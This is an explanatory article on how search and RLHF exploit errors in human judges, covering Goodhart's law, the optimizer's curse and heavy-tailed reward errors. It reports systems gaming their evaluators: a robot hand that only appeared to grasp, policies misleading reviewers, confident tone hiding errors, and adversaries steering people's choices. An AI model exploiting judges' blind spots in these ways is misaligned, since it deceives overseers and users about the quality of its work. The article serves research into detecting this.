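# Optimisation against unreliable human judges: how search and training exploit human error, and how it can be detected

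## What does it mean to optimise against a human judge?

Many computer methods that search for good designs, or train a system to behave well, use a numerical score to decide which candidates to keep. An engineer can write the score for a bridge as a formula in weight and load. Nobody has a formula for a handsome picture or a helpful answer, so some methods rely on a person's judgement instead. The person picks the better results, and the method then produces more like them. Optimising against a human judge means repeating this cycle to increase the judge's approval. The process also selects for results that the judge approves of by mistake.

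### The loop

The older family of such methods is interactive evolutionary computation (IEC). *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) defines it as evolutionary search in which a human user replaces the fitness function, the formula that ordinarily ranks the candidates. Takagi, who surveyed some 250 papers, traces IEC to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 presented a program that drew branching figures from a few "genes" for the number and angle of the branches. Dawkins picked a figure, the program made mutated copies, and he picked again. Over time, the figures came to look like insects.

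Later systems apply the same cycle to different material. SBART, a drawing program, shows 20 images at a time and breeds the next 20 from the user's favourites. The system in *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) uses a neural network that turns 20 numbers into a picture. The user selects the pictures to keep, and the program mixes their numbers and adds some random noise. The program receives only the user's selection, with no ranking of the pictures in it.

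Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) runs the same cycle on a *policy*, the model in training, whose outputs people judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the policy controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game. Contractors watched two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. Reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to watch, so a second neural network learned to predict the contractors' choices, and the policy trained on that network's predictions. People saw less than 1% of what the policy did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that training a backflip took about 900 human choices and less than an hour of a person's time, compared with some 70 hours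 of simulated practice. Chatbot training follows the same steps, with people judging written answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists these steps as collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it and optimising the policy, usually over several rounds.

The strength of the selection, or *optimisation pressure*, also matters. It is roughly the number of candidates the process tries for each one it keeps. It is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, where a policy writes n answers to one question, a model scores them, and only the top one is kept. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took n as high as 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A person breeding pictures in SBART for 20 generations, which Takagi puts at about the limit of human patience, looks at 400. Fatigue keeps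 the pressure low in interactive evolution, but a model that imitates the judge removes that limit.

When training alters the policy itself, there is no n to count, so researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a statistical measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started. For best-of-n it has an exact value, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n does, both to improve the outputs and to spoil them. KL divergence can therefore track the pressure within one method, but it is a poor guide for comparing two.

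### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes to decide whether a program works.

*True quality* is how well the program meets the standard its buyers care about, such as giving the right result on every input it will receive. The program has a true quality even if nobody ever finds out what it is. *Human judgement* is the reviewer's verdict after ten minutes. She reads the code, tries two or three easy inputs, sees sensible results and approves. If the program fails on very large numbers, its true quality is lower than she judged, and she has no way of noticing.

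Now suppose the company has far more programs than she can read, and trains a model on her past verdicts to predict what she would say. The model's score is the *learned reward*. It will tend to share her blind spot for large numbers. It may also contain errors she would never make, such as a high score for any program with many comments, because the programs she approved happened to have them. In a similar real experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave student programmers ten minutes per program. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, also has three rewards in its notation.

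There are thus two gaps, one between true quality and human judgement and one between human judgement and the learned reward, and a policy can gain score from either. The remedies differ. A thousand more verdicts from the same hurried reviewer will make the model a better copy of her, which narrows the second gap and leaves the first where it was. Giving her an hour and a good set of test inputs would narrow the first. (Interactive evolution in its plain form has no learned reward, and so only the first gap.)

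True quality is also the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers can arrange to know it, for instance by choosing programming problems with thorough tests. Elsewhere, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, studies often use one stronger judge as a substitute. Gao and colleagues did so openly, using a large "gold" reward model instead of people to supply all the labels. This is cheap and repeatable, but it cannot reveal errors that the stronger judge shares with the weaker ones. Comparing several judges with one another has the same limitation, since it reveals only the errors on which they differ.

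### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind the two gaps comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that he was responding to monetary measures that stopped working after central banks adopted them as targets. It also gives Marilyn Strathern's later wording, which most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

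Reviewers in the loop mostly approve good programs and reject bad ones, so approval is a fair guide to quality as long as nobody uses it to select programs. Once a process selects programs by approval, it favours whatever raises approval, and hiding a fault raises approval about as well as fixing it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

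A robotics experiment that varied the optimisation pressure shows the amplification. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), simulated robots chose their movements by searching many candidate plans for those that a learned reward scored highest. The two researchers labelled the training clips themselves, in random order, and their verdicts matched the true ranking more than 97% of the time on the pairs they felt able to decide. In one task, an arm had to open a drawer, which the policy from which the search started did in every run. With a reward trained on one researcher's 300 labels, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs under the gentlest search and in none of the 20 under hard search. When the true score replaced the learned one, search beat the starting policy on all five tasks (on one of them, only when the search was gentle), so search alone does not explain the failure.

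The human judges in that experiment were nearly always right, so the damage came mostly through the second gap. The usual check on a learned reward, which tests how well it predicts held-out labels, did not reveal the problem. On the tasks where returns fell, the learned reward still predicted between 75% and 97% of those labels. The labels covered ordinary clips, not the very unusual plans that hard search had reached.

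Goodhart's law does not always apply, and its effects vary in severity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimising the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, that is, on how often very large discrepancies occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a "no Goodhart" case, in which the measure stays informative however hard it is optimised, and the goal reaches its maximum. Which case a particular optimisation loop falls into therefore has to be measured.

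### What counts as exploitation

*Exploitation* is a gain in score that comes from the judge's errors rather than from better true quality. It can be measured by checking whether approval rises more than quality does, or whether judges err more often on the optimised outputs than on earlier ones. The most important error is approving a wrong output. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that judges accept as right.

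A little algebra shows where a rise in approval can come from. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, h the share of correct outputs that judges approve, and f the false positive rate. Then

approval = c × h + (1 − c) × f.

Better work raises c. Exploitation raises f. The invented figures below follow 100 programs, first before any training and then in three possible sequels.

| | Correct | Approved | Wrong but approved | Correct but rejected | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
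|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 60 | 15 | 5 | 20% | 30% |
| Honest improvement | 70 | 72 | 9 | 7 | 16% | 30% |
| Exploitation | 50 | 75 | 30 | 5 | 35% | 60% |
| Random error | 50 | 55 | 20 | 15 | 35% | 40% |

In the honest case, the judges are as fallible as before, and they approve 12 more programs because the policy writes 20 more that work. In the exploited case, the policy writes no more working programs than before, but the judges approve 15 more, so a company that looked only at the approval column would prefer this policy even though it is worse.

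The last row shows a hypothetical case in which the programs have not changed, but the judges are so tired that they toss a coin over every second one. They now make as many mistakes as in the exploited case, but they reject good programs as well as accepting bad ones, and the approval rate moves towards one half. Christiano and colleagues allowed for roughly this kind of error when they fitted their learned reward, by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. That assumption does not correct for errors that are always in the same direction.

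Either sign can mislead on its own. Approval, h, may rise while quality, f, stays the same because the policy lays out its correct programs more clearly and judges stop rejecting them. The error rate may rise because the judges were tired that week. The two together are much harder to explain away, and Wen and colleagues used both as their test. They also hid from the judges whether an output came from before or after training, and they compared false positive rates only on questions that both versions had got wrong. This restriction partly guards against mistaking real improvement for learned deception. A policy that really improves may fix its obvious mistakes first, and the subtler ones that remain would raise the false positive rate even if the policy had not learned to hide mistakes.

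### No intention is needed

In this field, "exploitation" need not involve scheming. In the standard example, from OpenAI's early experiments, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts on video. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it.

Presumably some early clips happened to show the hand in front of the object, people preferred those clips to ones where it was elsewhere, and training made the preferred movements more common. Lining a hand up with a camera is also easier than picking something up. Nothing in the training gave the policy a model of the judges or a goal of deceiving them. Dawkins's figures came to look like insects in much the same way, although no gene in the program stood for an insect. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which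 let the judges estimate depth. Since this changed what the judges could see but not the learning method, it is good evidence that the problem came from their view of the scene.

If selection and a fallible judge are enough for the judge's errors to be exploited, this should happen however the selection is done. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews cases in which optimisation adjusts a model's weights, picks among finished outputs or rewrites prompts, and finds that the scorer's errors are exploited in all of them. It also warns that the studies' tasks and measures differ too much to support one fitted law.

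### When approval is the goal

All of this assumes a standard apart from the judge's approval, and sometimes there is none. A person who breeds pictures for her own wall cannot be wrong about whether she likes the one she chose. Similarly, Takagi (2002), in the Japanese version of *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, observes that only the wearer of a hearing aid can tell how it sounds. If the aim is a sound the wearer finds good, then raising the wearer's approval achieves that aim. Takagi's 2001 survey also treats outputs that the user cannot tell apart as equally good, so the search aims for a region of acceptable results rather than a single best one.

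Even here, a person's first impression can differ from their considered one. Takagi notes that a person's ratings of the same image or sound fluctuate over time. Someone may like a picture at first glance but find it grating after a month, or find a hearing aid crisp in a quiet room but tiring in a restaurant. If the considered verdict is the one that counts, it serves as the true quality, and the quick verdict is a fallible judgement of it. A search that relies on quick verdicts can then find things that people like only at first.

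People can also easily mistake a judge's approval for the goal. The Japanese survey describes researchers who evolved filters to sharpen medical scans, and it argues that only the doctor who uses the image can assess the filter. That is true of how comfortable the image is to read. But doctors want the filter to help them find diseased tissue, and they could approve one that produces a crisp image in which a faint tumour has disappeared.

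## In what ways is human judgement unreliable?

Whether a search or training process can exploit a human error depends on what triggers the error. Some errors are triggered by the candidate being judged, and the process can exploit these by making more candidates that trigger them. If a doctor mistakenly approves an image filter because crisp pictures look trustworthy, every filter that adds crispness will benefit. Other errors depend on circumstances, such as the time of the decision, the order in which a judge sees things, or who the judge is. If the doctor approves a poor filter because it is late on a Friday, that doesn't help predict what she will approve on Monday. A process can exploit errors like this only if it also controls the circumstances.

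| Kind of error | What happens | What an optimiser must control to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | One judge gives different verdicts on the same candidates | Nothing it can aim at |
| Disagreement | Judges differ about the same candidates | Whose verdicts count |
| Contradiction | A judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | Which candidates the judge compares |
| Order effects | A verdict depends on what came before | The sequence |
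| Fatigue and exposure | Standards move as the work goes on | The timing |
| Steady bias | Verdicts follow a feature such as confident wording | The candidate |
| Missing information | The judge cannot see a fault, or does not find it | The candidate |

A policy that writes answers can most easily exploit judges' consistent biases and lack of information, because it controls little besides the answer. Other kinds of error matter more for systems that also decide what people see and when.

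### Variation and disagreement

The same person often gives different answers to the same question. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, offered students pairs of simple gambles and repeated each pair 20 times over five weeks, mixed with other gambles so that the students would not remember their earlier answers. On one pair, one student chose each gamble ten times, while another made the same choice all 20 times. A search cannot target this kind of inconsistency, because it is as likely to hurt a candidate as to help it. The search will sometimes keep a candidate that was judged favourably by chance, but asking the judge again usually reveals the error.

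People often disagree when they judge the same answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that the people who compared answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with one another about 73% of the time, whereas coin tosses would agree half the time. If every comparison had a right answer and each judge independently chose it with probability p, two judges would agree when both were right or both were wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73. Each judge would then be right about 84% of the time.

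That estimate depends heavily on assuming independence. Two judges who always picked the longer answer would agree every time, regardless of the answers' quality. Casper and colleagues warn that annotators' mistakes can be correlated. For example, judges who have to pick text that satisfies certain constraints may all come to prefer evasive answers with little content. Recruitment can also raise agreement, and OpenAI chose its judges partly for how well they agreed with its researchers. A high agreement rate is therefore evidence of low random error, but it is little help in ruling out shared bias.

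Training can also discard disagreement between judges. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard methods turn a 3–2 vote into the same label as a 5–0 vote. The policy then learns a preference shared by three people out of five as firmly as one shared by all five.

### Contradictory choices

Tversky designed five gambles to produce cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Gamble a offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, so gamble e offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was easy to overlook. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in the chance and choose the bigger prize, but to choose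 the better chance when the difference was large.

He picked the eight of 18 Harvard students who had leaned this way in a first session. Six of them then showed cycles, all in the direction he had predicted. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

Anyone who controlled the pairings could exploit this by giving the student gamble e, then offering to swap it for d, then for c, b and a. The student would usually accept each swap and end up with a, which he or she rejects 85% of the time when the alternative is e. The average winnings would also fall with every swap, from $1.83 for e to $1.46 for a.

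Whether such people really hold contradictory preferences is disputed. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a person whose ranking changes from day to day can produce the same percentages. Suppose someone ranks three options xyz on Monday, yzx on Wednesday and zxy on Friday. Each ranking is consistent, yet x beats y on two days out of three, y beats z on two, and z beats x on two. (By the same arithmetic, three perfectly consistent judges can produce a majority that goes round in a circle.) If every choice comes from some consistent ranking, the percentages must satisfy

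P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

Six of Tversky's eight students broke this rule, but only one broke it by clearly more than chance could explain. That student was not the one with the cycle described above. Regenwetter and his co-authors repeated the experiment on 18 students without screening them first, and again found one clear case.

The latest reanalysis, *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), is less sceptical. It covers Tversky's data and four replications, and finds significantly cyclic majorities in three of Tversky's eight participants and strong statistical evidence of such cycles in more than a fifth of participants across the replications. So real contradictions probably do occur, in a minority of people and with options designed to provoke them. The dispute matters less for optimisation than for psychology, because the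 walk from e to a depends only on the percentages, provided that enough time passes between offers for the student's ranking to change.

How often people show the cyclic pattern depends a good deal on the design of the options. Tversky tried three versions of the gambles on 36 other students. Thirteen of them showed the pattern with the original set, but only six did when he widened the gaps between the chances of winning.

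Tversky's second experiment is closer to judging somebody's work. Students chose between imaginary college applicants, described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill, and were told to give ability the most weight. Tversky selected 15 of the 36 students and built new applicants around the difference in ability that each of them tended to ignore. About 31% of the triples were contradictory, compared with the 20% he would have expected if each student had a consistent ranking but sometimes strayed from it. None of the students had noticed the contradictions, and a few denied them until they saw the record of their choices.

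People contradict themselves much less often when the options haven't been chosen to cause contradictions. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 university students compared their own motives in pairs and could also call two motives equally important. About 60% never contradicted themselves, and the average rate of contradiction was 4%, although one student's rate was 55%.

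### Errors that an answer can trigger

A confident tone costs a language model nothing, and it makes readers less careful. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write answers in an assertive or a cautious style, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and then checked the answers more carefully themselves. The crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors when the style was assertive. This is a steady bias in the sense that matters here, because a policy can raise its approval by changing its tone while it gets just as many facts wrong. (Agreeing with the judge's own opinions can work in a similar way, and leads to sycophancy.)

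The evidence on length and formatting is harder to interpret. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers. In 2024 its researchers added length and formatting to the statistical model that turns the votes into a ranking. Their post, *Does Style Matter?*, reports that longer answers tended to win and that length had a much larger effect than headings, lists or bold type. But a longer answer may contain more of what the visitor wanted, and it is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether visitors preferred the extra content or the length itself. Hosking and his co-authors could separate tone from accuracy only because they had checked the accuracy themselves.

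A policy can also exploit judges' lack of information. The judges of the robot hand could not see the gap between the hand and the object. But judges also miss faults in plain view. Casper and colleagues cite one study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model, and another in which people missed security holes that a coding assistant had introduced. Paying judges per item makes this worse because it rewards them for hurrying.

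*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* separates errors that better practice within RLHF could address from those it could not. The first group includes errors caused by carelessness or a restricted view. The second includes errors that arise because the task is too hard for the judge or because the judge can be misled. When a robot hand only appeared to be grasping an object, adding white lines to the scene was enough to correct the judges' view, but no such simple aid exists for a reader who cannot follow an argument.

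### Learning to steer people's choices

Psychologists found most of these weaknesses by having an idea and testing it. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a three-step method to test whether a machine could find them unaided.

1. They recorded people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions, and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from the choices and rewards so far.
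2. They froze that network and trained a second program, the adversary, to play against it. Reinforcement learning rewarded the adversary whenever the imitation person did what the researchers wanted.
3. They set the adversary against new, real people. In two of the three games, the first network followed each person's choices and passed its running summary to the adversary.

Training the adversary on live people would have taken far too long, which is also why RLHF uses a model in place of a person.

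In the first game, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary was meant to make people prefer one side, the target. It had to assign rewards before each choice and give each side exactly 25 in total, so it could change only when the rewards came. The researchers trained the imitation on records from 484 people and tested the adversary on another 157, who chose the target 70% of the time.

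In simulated games, the adversary did this by first rewarding the target side heavily. Once the player kept choosing that side, it placed the other side's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it, so they went unseen. When a player who tended to alternate tried the other side and won nothing, the adversary put a reward there on the next turn, when the player had usually gone back to the target side.

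These tactics were specific to people. Dezfouli and his colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and it moved the algorithm's choices to the target 73% of the time. The adversary trained on human records did so only 55% of the time, and the one trained on the algorithm moved the imitation person's choices to the target 58% of the time. Each adversary had evidently learned patterns in its opponent's choices that the other opponent did not share.

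The second game tested attention. In 350 trials, people had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one, which came up 10% of the time. This adversary knew nothing about the individual player and could only rearrange the rare trials. It learned from 770 people's records that mistakes on rare trials become more common as the session goes on, so it moved more of them towards the end. It did not bunch them all there, probably because people can stay alert for a short stretch. The 139 people who faced its schedule made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare trials came at random. That is about 23% more errors from the same stimuli in a different order. (People who breed pictures by computer also shift their standards as a search proceeds, though for other reasons than boredom.)

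In the third game, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of them with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to pay back. An adversary designed to maximise its own earnings played the partner. It repaid generously in early rounds, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. A second adversary, designed to equalise earnings, left a smaller gap between the two players than either the first adversary or the random partner did. The method can therefore be used whether or not the goal is good for the person.

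The three games are strong evidence that a system can learn people's weaknesses from ordinary records of their choices, and that what it learns also applies to new people. The models of human choice were small. The largest that the researchers considered had ten units, and a later study of the same kind of manipulation, *Attractor Inversion* by George, Iyer and colleagues, needed only four. The effect was somewhat weaker on real people than on the model. The first adversary moved the model to the target 76% of the time and real people 70%. Dezfouli and his co-authors suggest that the two groups of players may have differed, and note that an adversary can push a model into situations where its predictions are poor. The gap is larger in vision. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that image changes designed to fool neural networks also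 sway people, but far less than they sway the networks.

The percentages from these games are a poor guide to how people judge answers. The players chose actions to earn small rewards for themselves, and nobody asked them whether anything was true or well made. Two of the games offered only two actions, and the researchers sorted investments in the trust game into five ranges for the model. A tiny network could therefore cover everything the players might do, but a model of someone who reads essays has to handle any text. The adversary also controlled the sequence of events, and in two games it adapted to each player. A policy whose answers go to paid judges in random order lacks that control, but a chatbot in a long conversation has some of it, because it chooses each reply after seeing how the person responded to the last one. In that respect it resembles the partner in the trust game.

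## Why does selection favour the judge's mistakes?

Dezfouli's adversaries had to learn how people behave before they could exploit them, but simply selecting the highest-rated candidates exploits a judge's mistakes without learning anything about the judge. A judge rates some candidates too high and others too low, so the highest-rated ones include more overrated candidates than underrated ones. This happens even when the judge has no bias.

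### The selection formula

The judge gives each candidate a score h = q + e, where q is the candidate's true quality and e is the judge's error. Suppose that q and e are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviations σq and σe. The judge is then unbiased, meaning that if she rated the same candidate many times, her ratings would average out to its true quality.

A candidate with a high score may be a very good one that she rated accurately, or a decent one that she overrated. The probability that its quality is q is proportional to

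exp(−q²/2σq²) × exp(−(h − q)²/2σe²),

which multiplies how common that quality is by how common the error needed to reach h is. The product peaks where q/σq² = (h − q)/σe². It is another bell curve, so the peak is also the mean, and solving for q gives

expected quality = h × σq²/(σq² + σe²).

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. If quality and the judge's error vary equally, it is one half, and a candidate that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1 and an expected error of 1. Animal breeders use the same fraction to predict how much of a prize parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies this "breeder's equation" to language models that rewrite their own instructions.

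Selecting from more candidates still improves the quality of the winner, but it also increases the overrating. With σq = σe = 1, the best-rated of 4 candidates has, on average, a score of about 1.5 and a quality of about 0.7. For the best-rated of 16, the averages are about 2.5 and 1.25.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for analysts who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen project will be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three projects are worth the same and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 projects the figure is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

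Real differences between the options shrink the optimizer's curse, because the chosen option is more often the best one, but they shrink it less than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error and raises the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart. In that case the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time.

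The older name, the winner's curse, comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it and overpay. Experimenters borrowed the term and use it in several senses, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes. The sense used here is the gap between the winner's estimate and its own true value. *Valuing Winners* also points out that someone who only wants to pick the best option doesn't need accurate estimates, as long as that option ranks first. If the judge's errors are equally large for all candidates, the formula shrinks every score by the same fraction and doesn't change the ranking. The top-rated candidate is still the best bet, so the curse misleads only people who use its score to measure progress.

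That mistake can be large. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a language model proposed new instructions for itself and kept them if they did better on a small set of test questions, which stood in for the judge. With 16 questions, the model's final score exceeded its accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

The overstatement gets worse when most proposed changes are harmful. A change that lowers performance by one standard deviation of the measurement error passes the test only if the error in its favour is larger than that, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.5 standard deviations, so the harmful change looks, on average, like an improvement of half a standard deviation.

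Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before choosing. This pulls high estimates down, as the selection formula does. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that nobody had explained where the prior should come from, and that the adjustment usually doesn't change the choice. The first objection seems fair to me for novel candidates, but the adjustment does change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others.

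### When some candidates are harder to judge

One of those readers illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine may be off by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest of them reads 60. Each of these nine boxes holds 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

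The selection formula shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half the candidates are easy to judge and half are confusing. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for easy candidates and 2 for confusing ones.

| | Easy to judge | Confusing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| Share scoring above 3 | 0.36% | 9.0% |
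| Expected quality at a score of exactly 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Average quality of those above 3 | 2.7 | 0.8 |

Of the candidates that score above 3, about 96% are confusing. The judge does not prefer confusing candidates, and on average she gives both groups the same rating. But her ratings of the confusing ones spread more widely, so they fill both ends of the ranking, and selection keeps only the top. (In a contest between just two candidates, being hard to judge helps the weaker one and hurts the stronger.)

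In the mixed group, a higher score can even predict lower quality. A candidate that scores 2.25 has an expected quality of 0.86, while one that scores 3.5 has only 0.80, because it is much more likely to be confusing. A judge who knew whether a candidate was confusing could correct for this by requiring four times the score from a confusing one. Often she will not know, because people can misunderstand something without feeling confused.

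The outcome is worse still if poor candidates are the hardest to judge. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied best-of-n sampling when quality lies within a fixed range and the judge's errors are normally distributed, with a spread that depends on quality. They prove that, as n grows, the quality of the selected answer approaches the level at which the judge's errors vary most. If that level is below average, sampling enough candidates gives a worse result than picking one at random. This happened in their simulations with at most 512 candidates, and in one such case the score's rank accuracy was still 83%.

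### Noise, slopes and plateaus

The two-kinds example assumes one rating per candidate. Averaging several ratings reduces this random error, or *noise*. With 16 independent ratings of each candidate, the standard deviation of the error falls to a quarter. Confusing candidates then make up 71% of those scoring above 3, down from 96%, and the expected quality of a confusing candidate that scores 3 rises from 0.6 to 2.4. But averaging helps only if the judge's error differs from one rating to the next.

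Noise also has a limited effect on a search that runs for many generations, because a candidate's offspring do not inherit its lucky rating. But they may well inherit whatever made the candidate confusing to judge, which is how single noisy ratings draw a search towards the candidates that people judge least reliably.

Unlike random error, a steady bias rewards the same trait in every round of the search. Suppose a reader adds half a point to an answer's score for every unit of confident tone, and tone varies twice as much between answers as quality does. Tone and quality then contribute equally to the variation in scores, so half the gain from selection comes from tone. Averaging over more readers with the same taste does not reduce the bias. The offspring inherit the confident tone, so the next round starts from more confident answers and the search can push tone further.

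On a *plateau*, judges cannot tell the candidates apart, so their choices no longer protect quality from random change. For example, the reviewer who never tries her programs on very large numbers will not notice when those cases break. If each round of edits breaks 2% of the large-number cases that still work, a third of them will fail after 20 rounds, while her approval stays the same. Although the programs get worse, this is not exploitation by the definition used here, because the score has not risen.

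Hu and Tang describe how a plateau combined with noise can make the score appear to improve. If four rewrites are each one point worse than the current version, and the test's random error has a standard deviation of three points, the highest-scoring rewrite will outscore the current version about 84% of the time. If every round uses fresh test questions, actual performance falls by about 0.84 points a round on average, even though every accepted change comes with a reported gain. Hu and Tang compare this to the slightly harmful mutations that spread by chance in small populations.

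There is little evidence so far that this happens in practice. Some exploratory runs got worse, but the pre-registered runs did not repeat the decline. One possible reason is that most systems reuse the same questions, so a version that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and later rewrites have to beat that score.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort such failures by how the link between measure and goal breaks down.

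*Regressional* Goodhart is another name for the effect that the selection formula describes. A process that selects for a score also selects for the difference between score and quality, so a teacher who picks the highest-marked of a hundred essays will usually pick an overmarked one. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this cannot be avoided, whereas *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both are right in a way, because Bayes' rule can correct our estimate of the winner's quality but cannot find a better essay that the teacher undermarked.

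In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches candidates unlike those on which people learned to trust the measure. For example, a reader may have found that answers with five references are more reliable than answers with none. A search for references then produces an answer with 60, most of them irrelevant, which is unlike any she has seen. This can happen even without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a noiseless case in which a model passes the usual accuracy checks but recommends the most extreme treatment available. The model predicts a result comparable to the best possible one, but the true result is zero.

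*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so length is a reasonable clue to quality until a policy learns to pad its answers, which adds length without adding information. The robot hand that moved in front of the camera is probably another example, since it changed what the judges saw without moving the object.

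*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. A contractor who knows that the reviewer tests only small inputs can put less effort into everything else. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the incentive creates the problem, as in the (possibly invented) story of colonial officials who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 experiments to capture this variant, because they thought their models were too weak for such strategies. They warned that their results might not hold for more capable models.

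The categories overlap, and *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that "regressional" does not describe what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because Goodhart was talking about regularities that collapse, whereas under the selection formula a higher score still means better expected quality.

### When a few errors are enormous

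The formula depends on normally distributed errors, which rarely fall more than a few standard deviations from the mean. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines *heavy-tailed* errors, where the chance of an error larger than x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose a candidate's score of 10 is the sum of its quality and the judge's error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most likely explanation is 5 points of quality and 5 of error, because two values of 5 are much more probable than a 10 and a 0. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation of a huge score is a single huge error, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

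Kwa and colleagues prove a version of this for a process that accepts anything scoring above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of accepted items returns to the average before selection as the threshold rises. If the errors are light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit. Both results assume that error and quality are independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a worse case, in which score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scorers because errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than quality.

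RLHF usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from, but Kwa and colleagues show that this safeguard can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A policy could leave 999 answers in 1,000 unchanged and replace the last with one that the learned reward overrates by at least 1,000 points, which adds at least a point to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly a × log(a/p), where a is the new frequency of such answers (here 1/1,000) and p the old one. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, then p is one in a billion and the divergence is only about 0.01. If the chance falls as e^(−x), the divergence is about 1, and for normal errors it is about 500.

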